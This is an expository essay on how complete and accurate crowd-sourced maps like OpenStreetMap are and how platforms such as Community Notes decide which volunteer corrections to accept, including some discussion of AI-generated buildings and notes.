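Volunteers can fill a large gap quickly by importing an existing dataset. Most American roads entered OpenStreetMap through an import of the Census Bureau's TIGER street files. Without it, rural America might have looked more like rural China, where the law restricts detailed geographic data and Johnson and colleagues found that much of the countryside was missing from the map. But an import also copies its source's errors. Some of the data for Othello were badly out of date, and forest tracks across the country were imported as ordinary roads, so the total length of American roads on the map fell for years as contributors reclassified them. Ackland and Basiri note that critics also feared the import would discourage newcomers by taking away the easy first tasks.

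Humanitarian campaigns map places where few contributors live. They account for more than half of all building edits in sub-Saharan Africa, and Herfort found that cities in the least developed regions were on average better mapped than those in regions one or two steps up the development index. But in the later data, completeness in the poorest cities tends to jump once and then stay flat, which suggests that volunteers mapped them for a single emergency or project and did not come back. Anyone estimating completeness from a saturation curve would mistake that plateau for a finished map.

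Software can now outline buildings in satellite images faster than any mapping campaign, and contributors have added many of these outlines to OpenStreetMap. *New Paper "AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap"* (2025), a post on Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, summarises a study of them by Milan Fila, Radim Štampach and Benjamin Herfort. The study found that three quarters of the outlines are in the United States, Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya. In the one location where the researchers tested quality, the outlines were about as good as the providers had stated, but the software had missed a significant number of buildings. Contributors also edited machine-drawn buildings less often than hand-drawn ones, perhaps because the outlines needed less correction or because nobody was paying attention to them.

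Several organisations now publish machine-drawn building outlines separately from OpenStreetMap. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open global dataset, and Google's outlines are more complete than OpenStreetMap's in African cities. Such data can show that a building exists, but not that it is a clinic or that the clinic has closed. They can also make completeness harder to judge. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026) points out that Overture, a free map dataset, merges building outlines from OpenStreetMap and other sources, so its coverage depends on theirs. *OSM Completeness with Overture maps data* (2025) introduces the Heidelberg group's tool for checking OpenStreetMap against Overture anywhere in the world. The tool is quick and useful, but it won't count a building as missing if all of Overture's sources have missed it.

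### Why silence is ambiguous

OpenStreetMap's history records edits but not checks. If a resident looks up Jubilee Road and sees that its name is right, the history doesn't show it. So entries that nobody has changed, like those for most of the Bavarian wayside crosses, may be correct, or they may be wrong and unchecked.

An unchanged entry is better evidence of accuracy when more people would have noticed an error. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 entries on the map, 100 of them wrong. In the busy town, people who know the facts look at 90% of the entries during the year and fix every mistake they see. In the quiet town, they look at only 10%. If errors are spread evenly, the busy town ends the year with 910 unchanged entries, and 10 of those, or about 1%, are wrong. The quiet town has 990, and 90 of those, or about 9%, are wrong. An unchanged entry is therefore about eight times as likely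 to be wrong in the quiet town, even though that town's record has fewer corrections and looks more stable.

In Othello, 122 people edited the map over 18 years, but only seven did so on more than five days, and the map sometimes goes a month or more without an edit. On the streets that Quinn surveyed, four entries were out of date and nobody had disputed them. A hotel and a gas station had changed owners but still had their old names on the map, and two other places had closed or become something else.

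Quinn suggests comparing version numbers to see which kinds of place get attention, which is a reasonable start, but a high number or a recent date doesn't prove that anyone visited. In 2019 a marketing firm tried to update the details of Walmart stores across the United States in one mass edit, including the one in Othello. Edits like this change a store's record even if nobody has checked whether the store is still open.

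Blank space on the map is ambiguous in the same way, because a missing food bank could mean that the town has none or that nobody has added it. An AI system that looks places up in OpenStreetMap could easily tell a hungry resident of Othello that there isn't one. Training a model on the map can make such gaps harder to find. Ackland and Basiri argue that a model will overlook areas with little data unless its developers allow for the bias, and that people can see a gap in a map much more easily than they can detect its effects inside a model.

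## How accurate crowd-corrected maps are

A map can leave out most of a town's shops and still be right about the ones it includes. Researchers therefore measure accuracy using only the features they can match with something outside the map. They usually check the course of a road against an official map, but they often have to visit a pub to check its opening hours.

### The buffer method

Comparing two drawings of the same road is harder than it sounds. One mapper may draw a bend with five nodes and another with twelve, so the two lines have no matching points to measure between. The buffer method gets round this by treating the official line as the truth. The researcher draws a band of fixed width along both sides of it and measures how much of the volunteer's line falls inside:

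$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length of the volunteer's line inside the band}}{\text{total length of the volunteer's line}}$$

Suppose the official map shows Jubilee Road as a line 1,000 m long, and a volunteer has drawn a line of the same length. If the band extends 10 m to each side of the official line, it contains 850 m of the volunteer's line, an overlap of 85%. The other 150 m cuts a corner and lies between 10 and 20 m away. A 5 m band might contain only 600 m of the line, or 60%, while a 20 m band contains all of it. An overlap figure therefore means little without the width of the band. Some researchers instead widen the band until it contains 95% of the line and report that width as the accuracy.

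The result also depends on which line the band is put around. If the volunteer had drawn only the first 500 m of the road, but drawn it perfectly, the overlap would be 100% with the band around the official road, but a band around the volunteer's line would contain only about half of the official road. The method also doesn't distinguish between roads and other paths, so a footpath 8 m from the official line counts as a match.

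### Comparisons with official maps

*How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (Haklay, 2010) made the first systematic comparison of OpenStreetMap with official data, using Ordnance Survey maps of London and England. The volunteers' features were on average about 6 m from the official position, and motorways overlapped by about 80%. The other 20% may reflect reasonable differences in where mappers drew the line, since a motorway can be more than 30 m across. OpenStreetMap had captured only about 29% of England's area in its first four years, so the results describe only the places volunteers had reached.

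Whether an error of 6 m matters depends on how the map is used. *Assessing VGI Data Quality* (Fonte, Antoniou and colleagues, 2017) says it is unlikely to cause serious trouble in most land cover maps, but is enough to misplace a pond or a hedge. It would rarely send a driver to the wrong street, but it could put a bus stop on the wrong side of the road.

Jean-François Girres and Guillaume Touya extended Haklay's work to France, also in 2010, and looked at more kinds of error, including wrong attributes, out-of-date entries and logical inconsistencies. They found that contributors worked in very different ways and at different scales. They thought better data would require balancing contributors' freedom with respect for common specifications. OpenStreetMap contributors may never have read the wiki page on what counts as a minor road, for example, while official surveyors work from a manual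 that defines it.

In Mannheim, Germany, the match between OpenStreetMap and official data depended heavily on which was checked against which. Fulman and Mazumdar (2026), in *REST*, tested whether OpenStreetMap's paths were reliable as part of a study of where older people could find a seat during a walk. With a tolerance of 10 m, 97.6% of the length of official streets and 92.6% of the length of official footpaths and shared cycle paths lay near a line in OpenStreetMap. In the reverse comparison, only 81.3% of the OpenStreetMap network lay near an official line.

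The last figure includes paths that volunteers mapped but the official map leaves out, so it doesn't mean that volunteers misplaced almost a fifth of their network. Among the mismatches, Fulman and Mazumdar found additional small pedestrian connections in OpenStreetMap, particularly in residential areas. The official mapmakers include paths according to their importance in the landscape, so they omit many short cuts between houses. The researchers don't quantify how much of the mismatch these paths explain, and some of it may be real errors. The test also can't detect errors smaller than 10 m, so it doesn't show whether positions have improved since Haklay's study.

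### Checking details on foot

Official maps seldom record opening hours or whether a café has outdoor seating. In *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data*, Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues (2025) note that few studies of OpenStreetMap test such attributes because they are hard to evaluate.

For the conference talk *When Metadata Isn't Enough* (2025), a team in Brno, in the Czech Republic, collected its own reference data. The researchers walked more than 1,000 km over several months and recorded and photographed a few thousand objects. They chose the ten most common kinds of amenity on Brno's map: benches, waste baskets, recycling points, restaurants, bicycle parking, cafés, vending machines, post boxes, pubs and fast-food outlets.

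The details in OpenStreetMap were mostly right. Several attributes were correct in every case, especially those with a yes-or-no answer, while free-text entries such as opening hours caused the most problems. Positions were also good, with an average error of 2.6 to 4.0 m and a median of 1.8 to 3.1 m, depending on the kind of object. Fonte and colleagues say a good satellite positioning receiver can reach an accuracy of 2 to 3 m, so part of the measured error may come from the survey's own equipment.

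But the researchers could match only 34.94% of the objects they had recorded with anything in OpenStreetMap, so the high accuracy applies to only about a third of them. Waste baskets and benches were especially likely to be missing. The matching may also make the mapped positions seem more accurate than they are, because an object mapped far from its true place is likely to count as missing rather than badly placed.

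Benches matched much more often in Mannheim. Fulman and Mazumdar took 50 benches they had identified in street photographs and found a seat on the map within 20 m of 45 of them. They then looked in the photographs for 50 seats from the map and could see 47. With a sample of only 50, the true share of benches on the map could be between about 79% and 96%, but even the lower figure is far above the overall match rate in Brno. The Mannheim test was more lenient, because any seat within 20 m counted, including one at a bus stop. It also covered only central districts. Some of the photographs dated from 2015, so the three seats the researchers couldn't see may have been newer than the pictures.

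For buildings, the most common details are the type and the number of floors. Biljecki, Chow and Lee found in *Quality of crowdsourced geospatial building information* that both were highly accurate in most cases. They checked a sample of buildings in Google Street View, counting rows of windows to get the number of floors, so the sample includes only buildings visible from roads that camera cars can use. Such details are also unevenly available. Fewer than one building in twenty worldwide had a floor count at the time of their study, while Fulman and Mazumdar found usable counts for 72% of the residential buildings in Mannheim.

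Classifying land is harder than counting rows of windows, and later tests partly support Goodchild's doubts about untrained people doing it. Fonte and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers and experts judged land from images. The volunteers estimated human impact as well as the experts did, perhaps because the concept was new to both groups. The experts were better at recognising some types of land cover, but the volunteers improved over time, especially when they got feedback on their work, which OpenStreetMap contributors may never receive.

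### Do more contributors mean fewer errors?

Open-source programmers have a saying, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," known as Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. If the law holds for maps, places with more contributors should have fewer errors.

In 2010, Haklay and three colleagues compared the positional error of English roads in OpenStreetMap with the number of people who had mapped each area. Accuracy improved as the number of contributors rose, but improved little beyond about 15. OpenStreetMap's blog reported that Linus's law, the idea that more reviewers find more errors, applies to the map, which fairly describes the results up to about that point. The result is a correlation, though. Areas with many contributors are usually busy and may also have had better aerial images to trace, so 15 people would not necessarily have the same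 effect on a remote valley.

Other researchers later built a computer simulation to find out why the gains level off. It has a grid of 400 features, each of which can be up to 40 m out of place, and between one and 33 simulated contributors who move around the grid and edit. They are more likely to choose a feature with a large error. If a feature is $e$ metres out of place, its weight in the choice is

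$$w = 0.01^{\,1 - e/40}$$

The weight is 1 for a feature that is 40 m out of place, 0.1 for one that is 20 m out and 0.01 for one in the right place. A contributor is ten times as likely to choose a feature that is 40 m out as one that is 20 m out. The simulated errors followed the English trend closely, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The modellers suggest that people stop noticing errors once they become small. Their tests support this only weakly, because removing the preference for large errors changed the results little. In the simulation, an edit takes effect only if it reduces the error, so fewer attempts succeed as a feature gets closer to its true position. This simpler mechanism may be enough to explain the results. Errors were lower when contributors were more skilled, even when the number of contributors did not increase.

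That rule also limits what the simulation can show about Linus's law, because if no edit can make a feature worse, additional contributors can only help. Real contributors do make features worse or undo each other's work. *The Annotation Process in OpenStreetMap* examined objects with at least 15 versions and found that names and road classes often flipped back and forth. The flipping was not strongly correlated with the number of contributors. Many of the other mistakes were misspellings by people who typed a tag's value by hand instead of picking it from a list.

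The Brno team tested the law on attributes and mostly found no significant relationship between their accuracy and the object's number of contributors, number of versions or time since its last edit. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because most of the attributes were correct, which left few errors for any measure to predict. Still, counting editors would have been little help in finding wrong opening hours in Brno.

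Another objection is that few people are in a position to notice many map errors. Thousands of people may run the same program and meet the same bug, but hardly anyone passes a particular wayside cross with the map in hand. Goodchild and Linna Li argued in 2012 that mistakes in obscure features are therefore likely to survive, however many people contribute to the map. The largely unedited Bavarian crosses fit this argument. But Weigell points out that there is also little to edit about a cross. Crosses often stand where paths meet, which makes them easy to place, and most of what a mapper might add is either obvious on the first visit or impossible to find out. Obscure features may therefore get fewer corrections partly because they need fewer.

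### Judging accuracy from the edit history

Researchers have tried to estimate a feature's accuracy from its whole edit history, not just the number of people who edited it. The advantage is that they need no outside data, which *Modeling aggregated expertise of user contributions to assess the credibility of OpenStreetMap* describes as often unavailable and, for some features, older than the volunteers' map.

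Keßler and de Groot (2013), in *Trust as a Proxy Measure for the Quality of VGI*, gave each feature a trust score. The score rose with the number of versions, the number of users who had edited the feature, and edits to anything within 50 m of it. Nearby edits count as indirect confirmation, because somebody who edits the house next door has probably looked at the feature and left it unchanged. Tag corrections and reverts lowered the score. They sorted the values of each factor into five classes and combined the factors with equal weights.

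They then visited 74 features in one district, all with at least six versions, and compared the scores with what they found:

| Result of the field check | Features |
|---|---|
| Tags correct | 57 (77%) |
| Tags ambiguous | 9 (12%) |
| A minor tag wrong | 2 (3%) |
| Main tag wrong | 6 (8%) |

All but one of the features were in the right place relative to their surroundings, but on average about 37% of the tags the researchers expected for each type of feature were missing.

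The scores agreed moderately well with the field survey, with a Kendall's tau of 0.52. This statistic takes every possible pair of features and asks whether the trust score and the survey put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 0.52 means the score ranks about 76% of pairs correctly. Guessing would get half of them right.

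The score is less useful than this suggests. Keßler and de Groot calculated the 0.52 after removing outliers they could not explain, and someone using the score to find bad data would not know which features to remove. The sample also leaves out features with fewer than six versions, for which a substitute for a field survey would be most valuable. The survey also gives little reason to trust repeated editing to fix errors, since six features had the wrong main tag after at least six versions.

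A trust score can also penalise a good correction. When the resident changes Station Road to Jubilee Road, the edit adds a version to the history, which raises the score, but it also counts as a tag correction, which lowers it. The history does not show whether the old name was a mistake, the new one is a mistake, or the council renamed the street. Before the correction, the outdated name might have scored highly because nobody changed it while editing the houses nearby.

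Map entries can also be checked without a reference map by testing them against rules. Wang, Zipf and Meng, in *Intrinsic assessment of the attribute completeness and accuracy in OpenStreetMap road data*, compare speed limits with the defaults that traffic law sets for each class of road. In early work on Munich, they found that very few of the recorded limits broke their rules. This method can catch a limit of 500 km/h where somebody meant 50, but it may miss a wrong limit that is still legal, such as 50 on the map where the posted limit is 30.

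### When the official map is wrong

Comparisons such as Haklay's count any disagreement with the official map as the volunteers' error. Fonte and colleagues attribute this to the belief that official data always meet a minimum standard, and they point out that volunteered data are more complete and accurate than official data in some parts of the world.

Errors in the official map can make a volunteer's error look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the official line of a road lies 4 m north of the real road and the volunteer's line lies 3 m south of it. Comparing the two lines gives an error of 7 m, although the volunteer's line is closer to the real road. If the volunteer had copied the official line, the comparison would give an error of zero, although both lines would be 4 m out of place.

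Some official maps are inaccurate on purpose. Ordnance Survey's Meridian 2 dataset, for example, simplifies small shapes because it was designed for use at medium scales. The blog post *Accuracy vs Completeness* shows that in Mayfair, London, the dataset reduces the streets around a garden square to a single point. If the square is 100 m across, the real streets lie 50 m from that point, so a volunteer's correct drawing of all four sides would fall outside any band of ordinary width. The post's author admits that the comparison is a little unfair to Meridian 2, but it is just as unfair to treat such a map as the truth at street level.

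Outdated official maps cause similar errors. If the council renamed Station Road to Jubilee Road a year ago and the official map still has the old name, a comparison of attributes will mark the crowd-corrected map as wrong. Gheyas and colleagues point out that the quality of a direct comparison depends on how current the official data are. Some researchers instead train a statistical model to predict positional errors from a feature's shape and tags. Such a model can still work after the official map becomes outdated, but it needs good official data to learn from.

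The best remedy is to measure both maps against an independent source. Fonte and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Canavosio-Zuzelski and others that compared OpenStreetMap and two American government road datasets with stereo imagery, overlapping aerial photographs that allow precise measurement. A test like this can show where the volunteers' map is more accurate than the government's. The study covered only a very small area because suitable images were not available for more.

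AI systems make it harder to keep the data used to check a map independent of the map. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (2026) examines OpenFACADES, a published set of building descriptions that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) produced from street photographs. The model received each photograph along with the number of floors recorded in OpenStreetMap, so anyone who used the resulting floor counts to check OpenStreetMap would be checking the map partly against itself. The researchers ran the model again with only the photographs to see how much difference the OpenStreetMap floor counts had made.

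### When there is no single right answer

Some facts can be recorded correctly in more than one way. The Brno researchers found that two people can write the same opening hours differently and both be right, or one can give more detail than the other. They used ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, and found that it makes no allowance for this. Tags that contributors invent are also hard to check, because often nobody has written down which values are correct.

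Names can be harder still, because people may disagree about which one is right. Northern Ireland's second-largest city is called Londonderry in its royal charter, but many residents call it Derry. A surveyor who accepted only one name would count the other as an error, so the map's measured accuracy would depend on the surveyor's choice. OpenStreetMap can store several names for one place in separate tags, but most maps print only one or two of them. When contributors keep changing the main name back and forth, at least some of the edits may come from real disagreement rather than carelessness.

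A disputed border raises the same problem, and no survey can settle it. A researcher can check whether the line on the map follows a particular treaty or whether it matches the checkpoints on the ground, and the map may be right about one and wrong about the other. The government's map is not neutral evidence either, since the government is usually a party to the dispute. Official maps can also leave out places inside a country. The local government in Nairobi did not recognise the Kibera slum, so volunteers mapped its roads, clinics and water points. A comparison with an official map that left out the settlement would count all of these features as surplus.

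Researchers can still learn from the disagreement if they record it. Fonte and colleagues point out that when several people label the same place differently, their labels may reflect real conditions, such as a change of ownership or a mixture of land covers. A map that keeps only the latest value loses this information, although OpenStreetMap's edit history preserves some of it. An answer key used to test a chatbot can also leave out disagreement. If the key contains only "Londonderry", a model that answers "Derry" will seem to have made a factual error, and a developer who then corrects the model will have taken a side in the dispute over the city's name.

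## How a platform decides which corrections to accept

A platform has to decide what its shared record shows while contributors disagree, and it usually can't send anyone to check in person. Goodchild and Li's *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information* describes three ways to decide. The platform can let many people review each entry, give trusted moderators the final say, or test each entry against what geographers already know about the place.

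### Many eyes, moderators and geographic rules

Multiple contributors can help by confirming a report, as when a second person reports a wildfire close to the first, or by catching mistakes, which is the idea behind Linus's law. Goodchild and Li describe a mistake that went uncorrected. In 2009 a contributor to Wikimapia, a volunteer-made catalogue of places, labelled a golf course in Goleta, California, as the Glen Annie course and praised its rolling foothills and ocean views. It was actually the Ocean Meadows course, about 2 km to the south, which has neither. A correct entry for Glen Annie appeared in late 2011, perhaps because the researchers had drawn attention to the mistake, but the wrong entry stayed beside it on the map.

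The contributor had made more than 40,000 contributions and held Wikimapia's rank of Advanced User, which may have discouraged others from questioning the label. Moderation by trusted people generally has this weakness, because platforms tend to promote frequent contributors, who aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who knows one town well may also know nothing about the next. OpenStreetMap has a shallow hierarchy. Its Data Working Group, which had eight members when Goodchild and Li wrote, rules on disputes.

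A platform needs fewer people to check corrections if it screens them with geographic rules. The map company Navteq used hundreds of these rules to screen its customers' corrections. For example, a motorway exit has to leave the road at a small angle in the direction of traffic. Similar rules could flag a photograph of "Joe's Café" that somebody had placed in a park with no businesses nearby.

But a false entry can follow all the rules. Goodchild and Li tested a map of Allestone, an imaginary country that a five-year-old boy drew around 1800. Its irregular coastline, the branching of its streams and the spacing of its towns all resembled those of real places, so the tests didn't show that the country was imaginary. A change from Station Road to Jubilee Road would also pass, even if the council had never renamed the street.

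### Publishing first or reviewing first

OpenStreetMap publishes edits without review, so readers get good corrections at once but are also misled by bad ones until somebody notices. Google Map Maker, launched in 2008 to let the public draw features on Google's maps, had experienced users or Google's reviewers check newcomers' edits before publishing them. Goodchild and Li describe Google's employees as the final gatekeepers, but contributors with a good record faced lighter checks, and some of their edits went straight onto the map.

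In April 2015 people found a drawing on Google Maps of the Android robot urinating on the Apple logo, and another feature that spelled out "Google review policy is crap". Google switched off automatic approval and user moderation, and in May it suspended editing in Map Maker worldwide. It reopened the service in six countries that August, with regional moderators as an extra check, and later in 45 more. In November 2016 Google announced it would fold Map Maker into Google Maps, and it closed the service on 31 March 2017. The prank clearly caused the suspension but may not have caused the closure almost two years later.

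Reviewing edits first also takes a lot of people's time, much of it spent on trivial changes. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 3,888,805 edits that users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggested between 2011 and May 2023. Human reviewers accept or reject these suggestions. In a sample of rejected edits, the most common reason for rejection was that the edit made only minor formatting changes (36%). Another 20% misused the edit form to post questions, comments or status updates. The researchers also built a model to predict which edits reviewers will reject, so that people could concentrate on doubtful edits.

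### Counting votes

When several people report on the same fact, the simplest rule is to believe the majority. Suppose five residents each say whether the street is now called Jubilee Road. Each is right with probability $p$, and none of them knows what the others said. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each resident is right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct reports are about 31%, 36% and 17%. Together they make 84%, so the group does better than any of its members. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same sum comes to 32%, and the group does worse than its members. Adding more people strengthens both effects:

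| Each reporter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

A figure below 50% is realistic just after the street is renamed, when most residents still know it by its old name. A vote held then would probably reject a true correction, and adding voters would make rejection more likely.

The gain also depends on the reports being independent. If all five residents copy the name from one bus timetable that is right 70% of the time, they are either all correct or all wrong, so the majority is right 70% of the time. Even three copiers remove the gain, because they always outvote the other two. With two copiers and three independent residents, the majority is right about 78% of the time. The misplaced satellite images that Goodchild described have the same effect on a map.

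### Weighting reporters by reliability

A platform can also give more weight to reporters who are usually right. Suppose one resident, who is right 90% of the time, reports that a street is called "Jubilee Road", and three others, who are each right 60% of the time, report "Station Road". A simple vote picks Station Road by three to one. But suppose both names were equally likely to begin with and the reports are independent. The first report gives odds of 9 to 1 for Jubilee Road. The other three each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for Station Road, which multiply to about 3.4 to 1. Combining all four reports gives a probability of about 73% that the street is Jubilee Road.

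In a weighted vote, each reporter's weight is the logarithm of these odds:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their report counts as evidence for the other answer.

A platform seldom knows how reliable its reporters are. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating reliability without knowing the correct answers, for cases where several doctors had assessed the same patients differently. The method starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and estimates each person's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who made fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

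Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate error rates for each kind of answer. A volunteer who marks every shop as open, for example, is always right about open shops and always wrong about closed ones. This volunteer's answers don't help distinguish open shops from closed ones, so the method gives them no weight.

But the method estimates reliability from patterns of agreement, so copying can skew its estimates. If three residents copy every street name from the same old timetable, they will agree with each other, and the method may rate them as excellent and the two people who read the signs as careless. A platform can guard against this by including some questions whose answers it already knows.

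### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, which adds short explanations to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter), uses a different kind of weighting. It began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Such people are less likely to share sources and loyalties, so their agreement is better evidence than the same number of votes from one side.

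The software turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the terms plain names. The general mood, $\mu$, is the same for everyone. Contributor friendliness, $i_u$, is how readily a person calls notes helpful, and note helpfulness, $i_n$, is what the other terms leave unexplained. The last term multiplies a number for the person's viewpoint by one for the note's, so it is large and positive when both lie far out on the same side. The software infers these viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without any data on who is on the left or right.

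According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a note currently needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must also pass some further checks, including a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The general mood is 0.3, and nobody is especially friendly or unfriendly:

| | Rated helpful by the 80 | Rated helpful by the 20 | Rated helpful overall | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
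|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |

Note B passes with fewer votes than Note A, which fails because the raters' viewpoints explain much of its support. The prediction for Note A is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one.

A single line of opinion is a simplification, since people who agree about taxes may disagree about a war. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one line "to avoid overfitting" (fitting accidental patterns in the data) and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, people who share a bias that this line doesn't capture can look like opponents who agree.

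### Why most notes never appear

The example leaves out one part of the calculation. The software penalises large values of $i_n$, so that a note can't get a high score from a handful of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If $k$ people have rated a note, and $\bar{r}$ is their average rating after subtracting the effects of mood, friendliness and viewpoint, then

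$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

A note whose ratings average 0.8 reaches a score of 0.40 after nine ratings. With an average of 0.6 it needs 18 ratings, and with 0.5 it needs 36. A mildly favourable rating can count against a note, because it can add less to the note's total than it adds to the total required.

Many good notes stop getting ratings before they can be accepted. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had passed every other test in the main formula but lacked the required score. About a third had a high enough average and needed only more ratings of the same quality. Most of these were unlikely to get them, because 69% of those old enough to judge received no more ratings from established contributors after the third day.

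X publishes about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to earlier research that Laprevotte cites. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 English notes about health and found that the median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict took a median of another 7.2 hours. About 88% of the notes never got a verdict. Delay matters because posts spread quickly. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that a note reduced reposts by about 50% if it appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours.

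Coverage also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, classified 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Contributors wrote 413,950 of them in English but only 391 in Hindi, although India is among the countries that post most on X. India joined only in April 2024, which may explain part of the gap. X published 7.8% of the English notes, 5.8% of the Polish ones and 24.3% of the Serbian ones. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no published notes, even though X uses separate models to make publication easier in smaller communities.

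Laprevotte proposes a rule that compares a new note's ratings with those of notes that X has already published. It uses eight measures, including support and opposition in each camp, and publishes the new note if it does at least as well as several published notes on all of them. In a test on 857,256 notes, the rule accepted 75% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. In X's own rating data, a sampled group of Community Notes raters had graded the additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X had published. This is a good sign, but the grades are another measure of what people find helpful and don't show whether the additional notes were true.

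Counting readers' reactions instead would be quicker but much worse at identifying good notes. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar feature on the Chinese platform Weibo, which reviews notes before showing them. A note's quality had almost no correlation (0.068) with the number of likes, comments and reposts it received.

### Are the published notes right?

Both camps may rate a mistaken note helpful because they share the mistake, and a well-supported note may fail because one camp dislikes it. Stewart and colleagues cite a campaign group's report that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never reached the agreement needed for publication.

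Studies of the notes themselves have found quite different error rates. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Wu and colleagues took 634 health notes that X's contributors had rated helpful and used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to check them against their sources. The model classified 11% as citing irrelevant evidence and another 14% as misrepresenting what they cited.

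The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a note can be true and still cite a source that doesn't support it. One post falsely claimed that the American Heart Association had warned that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. The note on it linked to an association page about heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. Raters may not have opened the link. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, which is plausible, though an AI judge initially selected the notes. Two human experts then reviewed the 89 notes it had marked as misrepresenting their sources and found unsupported claims, misread sources and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

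### Rewarding people for agreeing

In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual verdict. New contributors needed a minimum score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this encouraged people to guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion, which would make their votes less independent and therefore less informative.

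After 1 October 2022, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members moved closer to the centre. In a fixed group of 1,202 users, the correlation between people's ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than other topics after that date.

The correlation may also have fallen because people started to rate notes on their merits instead of by side, as the designers wanted. Notes became visible to the public across the United States that October, so contributors may have taken more care once their ratings affected what everyone saw. The fall in notes on controversial topics fits the conformity explanation better, but the study can't fully separate the effects of the new scores from those of the public launch.

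Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting people by how consistent they are rather than how often they agree with the result. Their method predicts each person's ratings from the note, the person's general friendliness and their viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose actual ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who consistently dissents therefore keeps their influence. The method also predicted unseen ratings better than X's own method did. But someone who makes the same mistake every time is also consistent, so the method can't replace checking some notes against the facts.

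### Notes that AI systems write

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. For example, at least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. X then sets the writer's daily limit based on the percentage of its notes that are helpful minus the percentage that are unhelpful. A writer scoring 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% may submit 500.

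The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which belongs to the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. Miller and colleagues, who are on that team, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, but this may also remove a correct note because early raters disliked it.

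*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training AI writers on the community's ratings. A second model would learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and the writer would be trained to produce drafts that all of them were likely to rate well. The paper was a research agenda, but the Community Writer now uses a version of the language model Grok with additional training on Community Notes data. Training a writer on ratings carries much the same risk as training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. If contributors mistake fluent writing for accuracy, a model trained on their ratings will learn to write more fluently, whether or not its facts are right.

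X introduced another arrangement in February 2026. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and others rate the draft and may suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 pieces of feedback. Most of the feedback was ratings, and 10,458 pieces were written suggestions.

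About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% discussed whether the post needed a note at all. Nearly half contained nothing verifiable. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of a source (38%) or an editorial change (31%), and it adopted only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement. These adoption rates are estimates, because De and colleagues had Grok itself judge whether each suggestion was incorporated into the next version.

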